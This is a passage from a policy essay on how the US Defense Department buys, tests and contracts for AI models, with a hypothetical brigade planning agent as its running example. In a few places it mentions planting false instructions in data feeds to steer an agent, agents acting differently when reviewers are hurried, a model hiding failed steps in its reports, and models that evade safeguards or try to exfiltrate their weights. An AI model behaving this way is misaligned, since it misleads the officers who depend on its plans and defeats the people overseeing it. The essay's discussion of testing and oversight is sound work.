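Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to demonstrate the new approach. They include GenAI.mil, Agent Network and Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month. Actual users were to give the first demonstration of each project within six months. The CDAO ranks AI efforts by "speed and impact". It also measures how much people use each system and how the system affects missions. Those figures are to be the main basis for deciding which systems DoD keeps funding.

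One new purchasing criterion does concern how a supplier has trained its model. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", on the ground that ideological "tuning" can interfere with truthful answers. The strategy gives no method for measuring objectivity, and a benchmark of truthful answers would not show what an agent does when its reviewer is hurried. The criterion is still a precedent, because DoD has accepted that a disposition acquired in training can count for or against a model before it signs a contract. Advocates of alignment evidence would like to add some of their own tests at that stage.

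NSPM-11 extended the policy to all national security agencies in June. Its adoption pillar calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for making the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The stated aim of speeding up procurement is to close the gap between the models the public can use and those national security staff can use. The memorandum also requires assurance, and readers differ on how the two requirements fit together. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, read it as making speed and safeguards "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". That is a more demanding position than Hegseth's, which accepts the trade-off and favors speed.

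### The evidence this view still wants

Nobody in the leadership proposes to field models without checks, and security comes first. For a model to run on GenAI.mil, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out, a former official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both passed at the level for the most sensitive unclassified data.

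Most evidence about performance comes from use. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, directs DOT&E to require operational testers to accept validated automated test results and operational telemetry (data that running software sends back) as evidence, if both are realistic enough. A log of which plans officers accepted, altered or rejected could then count toward an operational evaluation of the brigade's agent.

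The instruction also covers AI that writes software. Developers must treat its code as "unverified input", and a human must approve any change it makes to functions critical to security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Teams must record which models and versions they used. For each AI-enabled capability, the military organization responsible must verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient and monitor them afterwards. This check could stop a bad release, but the organization that wants the capability also decides what counts as sufficient.

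The last safeguard is removal, and DoD can withdraw even a popular tool. NIPRGPT, the Air Force Research Laboratory's own chatbot, had reached 700,000 users by the time the trial closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. But usage figures alone would seldom identify the right tool to withdraw, because an agent that writes fluent, plausible plans will attract users whether or not the plans are sound. To measure mission impact, somebody has to check a sample of the plans against what happened on the ground.

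### Thirty days for the brigade's agent

DoD's first attempts took far longer than a month. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the project on February 9, and the service opened on August 31, 203 days later. Much of that work was building an environment that DoD would not have to rebuild for each new version. The 30-day rule is more plausible for a replacement model in an already authorized system.

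Suppose the brigade already uses the agent, and the supplier releases a new model on day 0. The program has prepared its tests in advance and can run 20 copies of the agent at once, each taking ten minutes to make a plan. These figures are invented, but they show roughly how much testing the program could fit in.

| Days | Work | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Install the model in the authorized environment, check its configuration and attack it | Whether it may run on the network |
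| 8 | Repeat the 2,000 exercise plans (about 17 hours) | Whether errors on familiar ground have increased |
| 9–12 | Repeat them under five bad conditions, such as missing reports or false maps (about 83 hours) | How far performance falls when the inputs are poor |
| 13–15 | Five officers grade 200 plans from the old and new versions without knowing which is which | Whether the new plans are better |
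| 16–21 | Plant false instructions in the logistics feeds | Whether an enemy could steer the agent |
| 22–26 | One staff uses the agent in a command-post exercise | Whether officers catch its mistakes |
| 27–30 | Review the results and decide | Release it, limit it to one battalion or keep the old version |

These tests are respectable, and a determined program could also compare how the agent behaves with careful and hurried reviewers. But if the new version does worse with false maps, the contractor might adjust the agent's instructions or tools, and the schedule leaves no time to repeat the whole sequence. The right decision on day 30 would often be to keep the old version for another month, if the supplier still offers it.

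Other evidence cannot be gathered in a month. An independent operational test with several brigades takes longer than that just to organize. Finding out whether officers check plans less carefully after six months of good ones takes at least six months. Testers can load three months of old planning history into the agent, but that only approximates the history the new model would have accumulated itself. If the comparison of reviewers shows a difference, identifying the objectives behind it requires a research project.

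The 30 days run from public release, so a program can gain time if the supplier gives DoD early access and testers do the slow work before release. Without early access, each extra month of testing uses up a quarter of the four months in which a version is the newest. The program loses only the new model's improvement over the one already in use, which may be small for route planning.

### Kane and Chaudhry's objection

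Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make the most direct criticism of the policy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, though they share much of its aim and agree that many barriers were "long overdue for removal". Jordan Kane is an AI fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Waivers can remove testing requirements, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that DoD never built the capacity to evaluate the models it was now letting through.

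They list shortages of staff, computing power, usable data and evaluation methods, along with slow network authorization. In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The CDAO's Responsible AI Office began building clearer test processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff. A newly hired engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. DoD relies largely on benchmarks that vendors supply. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven, the targeting system that US forces used in Iran, identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say DoD cannot independently tell whether the gap has narrowed.

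Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. By mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry, DoD had missed the deadline for all three and set up none of them.

They wrote that it had also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the priority projects and had said nothing about the projects' status. The claim that it said nothing is overstated, since DoD publicly launched Agent Network, the second of the projects, in June and released user figures for GenAI.mil, though a launch announcement is not a demonstration by users. The missed deadline weakens the leadership's case more than an ordinary delay would, because the demonstrations were supposed to show that learning from use works.

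Some of Kane and Chaudhry's critique needs correcting. They attribute a one-month deployment mandate to NSPM-11, but that deadline appears only in the January strategy. They also say the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. It does assign the writing of test methods and a joint assurance strategy, with the National Security Agency's director involved in both, and it calls for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. But it does not specify who will test a given model, so their criticism still holds on that narrower point.

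Their best argument is that learning from use can be deadly. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely on automatic, and their operators had learned to trust them. Patriot had decades of testing behind it and did one narrow job, but its users still discovered its fault only by killing people on their own side. Kane and Chaudhry add that thin evaluation defeats the purpose of fielding quickly, since operators bypass tools they have learned not to trust.

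A defender of the policy can reply that most early use is nothing like Patriot. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and a bad draft of a travel form does little harm. Use also produces records of real tasks and of the corrections people made, which evaluators lack. Testers can turn those records into benchmarks and rerun them on every new model, much as the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends. An office that waits until its evaluation staff is complete would not have those records, and there would be little reason for anyone to fund the staff.

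This reply is good for office work and fair for the brigade's agent, as long as officers actually check its plans. It is poor for Agent Network, whose scope in the January strategy runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose recommendations treat autonomous drones as the hard case, likewise wants DoD to accept more risk and discard failures quickly, but wants testing "modernized, not eliminated".

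Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security accreditation, followed by monitoring, the default for models that change often. They would keep a separate, independent evaluation of whether the model does what its vendor claims. The brigade could then have a new model on its network within days, but could not use it to plan a real movement until the evaluators had accepted the results.

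## The case for independent testing before fielding and after major changes

Operational testers have long held that someone with no stake in a system should test it in realistic conditions before troops depend on it, and again after any major change. Kane and Chaudhry's call for separate evaluation is a recent form of this position. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote much of the testers' position into its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027.

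### Why the tester should have no stake

The case for independent testing rests on incentives and holds even if everyone is honest. A contractor earns money by delivering, and a program office needs its system to look useful, especially now that the January strategy ties funding to usage and mission impact. These incentives can influence the dozens of small choices both make about a test, such as which exercises to include and whether to attribute a bad run to the agent or the test equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that in Air Force practice, the program office also develops the master plan that contains the thresholds and evaluation criteria.

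Suppose a version of the brigade's agent is not good enough but has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the program runs ten unrelated tests and reports only the best result, it has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of reporting a pass, even if every number in its report is true. If an outside tester instead chooses one test beforehand and reports the result either way, the chance is 5 percent.

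An independent tester still needs a good test, because an outsider who only counts bad plans will learn as little about the agent's objectives as the program would with the same test.

The second premise is that nobody can undo a failure in combat. Learning from use finds a fault only after it has harmed someone, as happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. This premise is weaker for the brigade's agent than for a targeting aid, because an officer can reject a bad route before anyone drives it. But all brigades using the same model version share its faults, which may all surface in the first week of a war. Few of the millions of routine peacetime requests will come from an enemy trying to mislead the agent, so they will reveal very little about how it copes with deception, which testers can simulate.

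The third premise is that operators stop using tools they do not trust. The National Academies committee treated justified confidence as instrumental in getting users to accept AI in the field. A good test report, unlike usage figures, shows a staff where the agent fails. Officers who know that it handles roads well but river crossings badly, for example, can check plans with river crossings more closely.

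### The 2023 study for the Air Force

The National Academies committee heard from Air Force test leaders and other speakers. Its initial questions seemed narrow, but it found that it could not separate the technology from the Air Force's bureaucracy. Participants in the sessions often said that the Air Force had "a tiger by the tail".

One speaker told the committee about test culture: "We are not classically trained to do this." The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI. The few examples of AI it knew of, such as Project Maven, were added to major programs already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. The committee also endorsed an earlier call by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, for a culture in which testing runs continuously from requirements to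 maintenance.

The National Academies committee's main remedy was to appoint a general or senior civilian as "champion" for AI testing, with experience in both AI and testing and delegated power to reorganize. It found that nobody below the Secretary and the two service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the department. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the committee thought the post too weak. The Air Force chief of staff had earlier put one general in charge of experimentation while a similar study of that subject was still under way, and the committee judged the result a great success. It advised against giving the champion's job to the service's chief data and AI officer, because testing requires its own expertise. The argument for independence also counts against that choice, because an officer whose job is to spread AI has a stake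 in the test results.

The committee warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delay, and that testers might discard a system that did better than expected because it missed a narrow specification. It recommended matching new AI to requirements that DoD had already approved, as the Maven team did when it searched the requirements databases for needs that commercial image recognition could meet.

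It also concluded that AI needs "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. This complicates the case for independence, because a tester who has spent a year helping to improve an agent will find it hard to fail that agent. Both aims can be met if testers share data and tools with the designers from the start and the people who judge the results report to someone outside the program.

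A system must also be designed for retesting. According to the National Academies, the Air Force must be able to detect when a model departs from expected performance in operation, retrain it on the new observations, and then evaluate it under both old and new conditions. The equipment therefore has to record usable data. Some makers of self-driving cars save the data from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. The brigade could similarly save every plan an officer rejects, along with the inputs behind it. The requirement has to specify this from the start, or testers will have no such cases to rerun on the next version.

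Some of what the committee wanted has since become policy. DoD's AI test manual requires monitoring and criteria for retesting after fielding, though it excludes generative AI. The September 2026 software instruction allows data from live use as test evidence. The committee's advice on approved requirements is out of date because it relied on JCIDS. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever gave one person the champion's full powers. Even if it did, a champion in one service would have little influence over frontier models that the CDAO buys for the whole department.

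### What the Senate committee wrote

The Arms Control Association reported that the committee's text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. It also draws on the work of Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described Kelly's aim as making sure that humans keep authority over lethal force.

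Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never clearly defines the phrase. The Senate text would give it content by listing what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way for them to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

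A tester can check most of these directly, for example by pressing the stop button in the middle of an engagement. The logic behind a selection is harder to record when the system is a language model, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced the selection.

The text would also turn the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law and specify criteria for testing them. The review would change little, but DoD could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The Deputy Secretary might still be able to waive a review for urgent need, depending on how closely the final law copied the directive.

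DOT&E would have to ensure that covered systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. An adaptive adversary watches what the system does and changes tactics, so a fixed list of tricks is not an adequate test. An adequate test of the brigade's agent would have a team plant a false bridge report, see how the agent responds, and try again with a better deception. The useful result is how much time and access the team needed to make the agent send a convoy the wrong way. This is a large task for an office whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds. The meaning of "ensure" is also unclear. An office that can only report on a weapon cannot ensure that it works, so if Congress wants DOT&E to be able to stop a weapon, it will have to write that authority into the law.

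Finally, the text would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could reveal faults that recur across programs but look like isolated events within each one. Supporters of quick fielding have more reason to like this provision than any other in the bill, because it organizes what users learn. The reference to "unintended behavior" is also the closest the reported provisions come to addressing a model's goals, but the repository would record such behavior only after it had happened.

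These rules concern the use of force, so most of them probably would not apply to the brigade's agent. Other parts of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are more relevant. One section covers security standards for DoD's AI agents. Another would place a condition on DoD itself by limiting certain funds until it reports on the software pathway and revises how it implements that pathway. The bill also has a section on improving an alternative test pathway for designated programs, so the committee does not seem to regard the traditional sequence as the only acceptable one.

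### How far the bill had got

The close floor votes on this year's bill provide almost no evidence about support for its AI provisions, because the objections were unrelated to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9. The House then voted down the rule for debating its bill, and on July 14 the Senate failed, by 50 to 46, to limit debate on taking up its committee's text. Senate Democrats were objecting to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). When the House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, Democrats there mostly voted no for the same reason, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

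In September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) expected the House and Senate to begin negotiations, possibly using the Senate committee's text because the full Senate had not passed a bill. The House text and the Senate committee's text were still the current versions in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act. By early December, there was no public sign that a final version had become law, so everything in the Senate text remains a proposal. Since fiscal year 1977, the annual defense authorization act has become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, or about mid-November, so this one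 was late.

The House has leaned the other way on acquisition. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found it more inclined to favor industry and innovation, and the Senate at times "more rigid". Even the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* lists both faster fielding and congressional oversight among the bill's aims. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of test facilities, including academic and commercial ones, and allow regional test hubs. A committee amendment would require the CDAO to report on how it gathers workforce views during and after AI deployment. More test ranges would shorten the wait for a test, one of the main complaints against testing, but neither proposal would require programs to wait for test results.

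Industry's position matters for testing mainly because it affects what testers can access. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that both bills would presume broad government rights in whatever a contractor delivers. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to justify them with clear and convincing evidence. The Chamber wants to keep the present system, under which DoD negotiates and pays for additional rights. The presumption would help independent testers by letting them examine technical data that contractors now withhold. It would help much less with frontier models, because the companies may never deliver the parameters. Field also notes that the Senate version does not address how the rights would reach commercial suppliers and subcontractors.

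### The decision this view would gate

Under the brigade's user agreement, an official already decides whether each version of the agent is ready. Before releasing a version for real planning, that official would have to wait for testers outside the program to report that it had met criteria set in advance. This goes further than the present statute on major programs, which requires a report but does not require that the results be favorable. The sponsor could still buy the agent, and the brigade could still try it in exercises. A bad result might also limit the release, for example to administrative moves inside friendly territory.

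The system would have to pass independent testing again after a major change, so it matters who decides which changes are major. If the program office decides, it has the same reasons to call a change small that it had to call the first test a success. A new underlying model, a new kind of task or a new tool that lets the agent issue orders should each count as major. For lesser changes, an independent tester could define in advance which ones require retesting and spot-check how the program office applies that definition.

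### Is it a category mistake?

A more fundamental objection is that operational testing was invented for fixed designs. Testers examine one aircraft, and the factory builds hundreds like it. A model that changes every few months has no fixed design to certify, so asking whether "the model" has passed is the wrong question.

The objection treats two kinds of change as one. The National Academies pointed out that most AI models do not learn by themselves in the field. Their makers train, test and deploy them, and someone has to repeat the tests after retraining. At any moment the brigade is running a particular version, and testers can check whether that version sends convoys over weak bridges. The agent's stored planning history does change in use, but the brigade can clear it periodically.

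The objection that updates make test results obsolete also applies to learning from use. If test results from last month's version don't apply to this month's, neither do last month's user logs. Both approaches need some reason to think that evidence carries over from one version to the next, and how quickly it expires is a real problem for both.

The objection holds only against a single certificate issued before fielding and valid until retirement. That would be a mistake for such a system, as the 2023 committee said when it asked for continuous testing. An approval can instead specify a version, the conditions it covers and the changes that end it. Directive 3000.09 already takes roughly this approach to autonomous weapons by requiring a new review when changes take a weapon outside its earlier approval.

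If the supplier changes a hosted model without telling anyone, such an approval lapses unnoticed and the brigade goes on using an agent that no tester has seen. Testers have no authority over the supplier, so the contract has to require the supplier to give notice of changes.

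## The case for setting the terms in the contract

Only the supplier can provide some kinds of assurance, such as notice of changes, and it owes DoD only what it has agreed to. Some people who want more assurance therefore think the decisive moment is the competition and the signing of the contract, which is earlier than the testers place it. DoD cannot shape a commercial model, because the model exists before the purchase begins. But it can choose among several models, and it can write into the contract the right to test the model, see its records, keep using a particular version, and be told about incidents.

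### Why these rights cost more later

Before the award, several companies are competing, and if the favorite refuses to provide test access, a rival can offer it. After the award, DoD deals with one company, whose model it has already authorized and trained people to use. Suppose moving the brigade's agent to another model would cost $3 million. If the program finds in the second year that it needs certain test records to continue, the supplier can charge nearly $3 million for them, and paying would still cost DoD less than switching.

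Dependence can build up quickly. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely so heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model, that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep it if the company told them to stop using it.

DoD's rights also depend on the type of contract. Ordinary federal contracts come with standard clauses and a statutory procedure for disputes. Agreements called "other transactions" are outside that procedure, as Tillipman points out, and contain only what the parties negotiate. If DoD forgets to ask for a right, there may be no standard clause to supply it. The CDAO used an other transaction for its 2025 award to Anthropic, a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.

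Many programs never deal with the model's developer. The brigade's contractor, for example, licenses the model and can pass on only the rights in its license. In a White House budget office memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) warned agencies that what they learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. DoD therefore has to put its terms in the request for proposals, so that contractors negotiate them with developers before they bid.

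### What the terms would cover

Evidence submitted with the bid can affect who wins. Vought's memorandum allows agencies to use suppliers' disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation lists them among its evaluation factors. Bidders should have to name the exact version they tested, because a company that bids in March and delivers in September may deliver a different model. DoD could also set the test itself. For example, every bidder for the brigade's agent could run the same 200 planning problems, half of them with a note that the reviewer is in a hurry, and submit all the plans.

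After the award, government testers need access, which can take three forms. With queries only, they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With the weights (the model's learned parameters), they can also examine its internal processing. With training records, they can check what the developer rewarded. Even query access needs careful drafting. OpenAI has said that it controls and updates a "safety stack" of classifiers around its military service. Testers who query a model through such filters see the combined behavior of both, so they need a right to query the model alone. They may also need an exemption from the supplier's acceptable use policy if it forbids the attacks they have to try.

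Suppliers will resist handing over the weights, and federal policy is divided on whether to ask. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling suppliers to disclose them, while DoD's AI test manual tells testers to seek them. As a compromise, the supplier could run the government's test code on its own machines. The weights would stay with the supplier, but the supplier could watch the test.

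A frozen version is one the supplier promises to keep running unchanged. Suppose the supplier releases a model every four months and independent testing takes two. If the first new version fails, the brigade must stay on the old one until the next has arrived and passed, which is six months after the first replacement came out. In general, to be able to reject *k* versions in a row, a program needs the old version for *kr* + *t* months after the first replacement comes out, where *r* is the number of months between releases and *t* is the number of months testing takes. The brigade would need ten months to reject two in a row. Security fixes complicate this, because a version that never changes keeps its known vulnerabilities.

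The contract should define which changes the supplier must report, and these have to include more than changes to the weights. A supplier can also change what the agent proposes by altering the hidden instructions that the model receives with every request, or the filters around it. The contract might require notice of any change to the weights or hidden instructions, and of any change to the filters that alters how many of a fixed set of requests get through.

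Incident reports matter because the supplier can learn of problems from all its customers, while DoD sees only those that arise in its own use. If a shipping company finds that the model hides failed steps in its reports, a brigade using the same model has no way of knowing unless the supplier is required to tell DoD.

When a contract comes up for renewal, DoD regains some of the bargaining power it lost at the award. Vought told agencies to add his terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before they exercise any option to extend. The brigade's contracting officer could refuse to extend the license unless the supplier had met its reporting duties and the current version had passed an independent test. The threat is credible only if the program has another model ready.

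### What US policy already uses contracts for

The White House already relies on contracts to protect the government from its AI suppliers. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For the brigade's agent, this is stronger than a requirement to notify DoD of updates, because DoD could refuse one. But NSPM-11 sets no standard of evidence for the approval, so an official could approve every update without reviewing it. The ban on preventing use is also hard to reconcile with a service that the supplier hosts and filters, since a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system.

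NSPM-11 also directs DoD and other agencies to end, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts on which they are subcontractors. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year, for example for test arrangements, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is broad enough to cover a supplier that keeps changing its model in secret. It less clearly covers a supplier whose models prove hard to steer, because the memorandum makes steerability the agencies' duty.

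DoD's newest guidance on buying AI concerns two dispositions of the model. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20, 2026, DoD's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders how to apply President Trump's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, language models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Tenaglia attached three templates that buying offices can adapt: a memorandum for choosing how much documentation to demand, wording for the solicitation, and wording for the contract.

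Vought's memorandum, which the guidance carries out, lists the evidence that agencies should ask for:

- In every purchase, they must request the acceptable use policy, summary cards on the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for reporting bad outputs.
- Where the planned use calls for more, they may request an account of training steps that affect factual accuracy, the hidden instructions, the filters, the results and methods of bias tests, and benchmark scores for qualities such as honesty.

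Agencies should make these requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. All the listed evidence comes from the supplier or developer, and an agency could accept it without running the model. Vought also exempted national security systems, probably including the brigade's agent, though he encouraged agencies to apply the memorandum to them. Even so, the guidance provides a list of documents, a place for them in the bid and a remedy, all of which the January strategy's criterion of "model objectivity" lacked. A buying office could use the same template to ask how a model behaves when its reviewer is hurried.

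### The dispute with Anthropic

The most bitter contract dispute of 2026 was over what DoD may do with a model. Anthropic, the first frontier company on US classified networks, had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required DoD to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days.

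Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence of events from a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company agree by February 27 to all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth directed DoD to designate the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and DoD's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

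DoD argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and an executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this questioning raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" after becoming embedded in military systems. The principle doesn't depend on who is in office. An article in Lawfare raises the question of whether a future president should be able to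 drop xAI if that company refused to support civil rights enforcement.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode abroad reflected a misunderstanding. Its limits were written in the contract, where DoD could read them. Experts at the University of Oxford (2026) noted that DoD could have ended the contract or held a new competition if it disliked those limits. Anthropic objected to a designation whose effects went well beyond the lost sale. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the appeals court had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

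The courts have split, partly because DoD used two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower one. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her ruling left DoD free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 supply chain law. The majority held that the risk depends on what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The case was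 still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it.

Some of the majority's reasoning applies to every frontier supplier. The judges wrote that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that DoD cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber". At oral argument, one of them called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models DoD bought instead are no less opaque, and their makers also retrain them. A contractual right to keep using one version while testers examine the next would reduce the risk of unwanted changes in behavior,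 whoever the supplier is. It would not have settled this dispute, which was about whether a model should follow the buyer's intent or the maker's when they disagree.

### The agreements that followed

OpenAI announced an agreement with DoD within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". After public protest, he announced an amendment stating that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. According to Tillipman, the main difference from Anthropic's position is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's terms refer to laws and policies that DoD interprets first.

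In the May 2026 agreements on classified networks, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle all accepted "lawful operational use" as the standard. DoD has good reasons to like this arrangement. No supplier's usage policy should interrupt a lawful operation, and DoD is less likely to lose all eight suppliers than to lose a sole supplier. Critics answer that when DoD judges whether its own use is lawful, any correction is likely to come months or years later.

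"Any lawful use" also creates a problem for testers. Hegseth's strategy directs DoD to use models without usage policies that may limit lawful military work. But when the brigade's agent declines a request, the cause may be a supplier's policy, a safeguard DoD would want, or a fault. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. A contract could settle this by listing the refusals DoD accepts, and testers could then count any other refusal as a failure. It is not publicly clear whether the eight agreements do this, or whether they provide for test access, frozen versions or notice of changes.

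### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed making some of these duties law. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to describe their security practices and who can access the model weights, and disclose their models' past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviors.

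Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. A company that releases a model every four months would therefore certify at least once while each version was its newest. Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

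The seven-day limit gives suppliers some room because a company can take its time deciding whether a behavior is material. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would start the clock when the company discovers a behavior that DoD's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. It lists "deceptive behavior" as reportable and allows only 72 hours if a model tries to exfiltrate its own weights. It would also put the reporting duty into every contract for a frontier model that the secretary designates, with no dollar threshold, and require DoD to pass the reports to the contracting officer.

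The contractor that builds the brigade's agent would almost certainly fall below $100 million, though the company behind the model might exceed it through other deals. The four contracts that DoD awarded in 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, so whether a company exceeds the threshold may depend on whether the rules count the ceiling or the money spent. Neither bill would require DoD to wait for a report before a purchase or renewal. The contract would have to set that kind of condition, for instance by suspending updates until DoD had reviewed any new evasion of safeguards.

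The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Jackson of Texas, takes a gentler approach. It would have DoD write guidance on insider threats that contractors would not have to follow. A company that did not disclose its model's behavior would therefore breach no duty under it.

### Self-interested evidence and reluctant suppliers

Suppliers have as much interest in favorable results as programs do. Contract terms can reduce the problem by fixing the tests in advance, requiring suppliers to report every result, and letting DoD repeat a sample. Suppose a bid reports 50 results, five of them false. If DoD reruns ten, chosen at random after the bid arrives, it has about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. DoD would still have to distinguish false results from ordinary variation between runs, and rerunning tests can't reveal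 problems the tests didn't cover.

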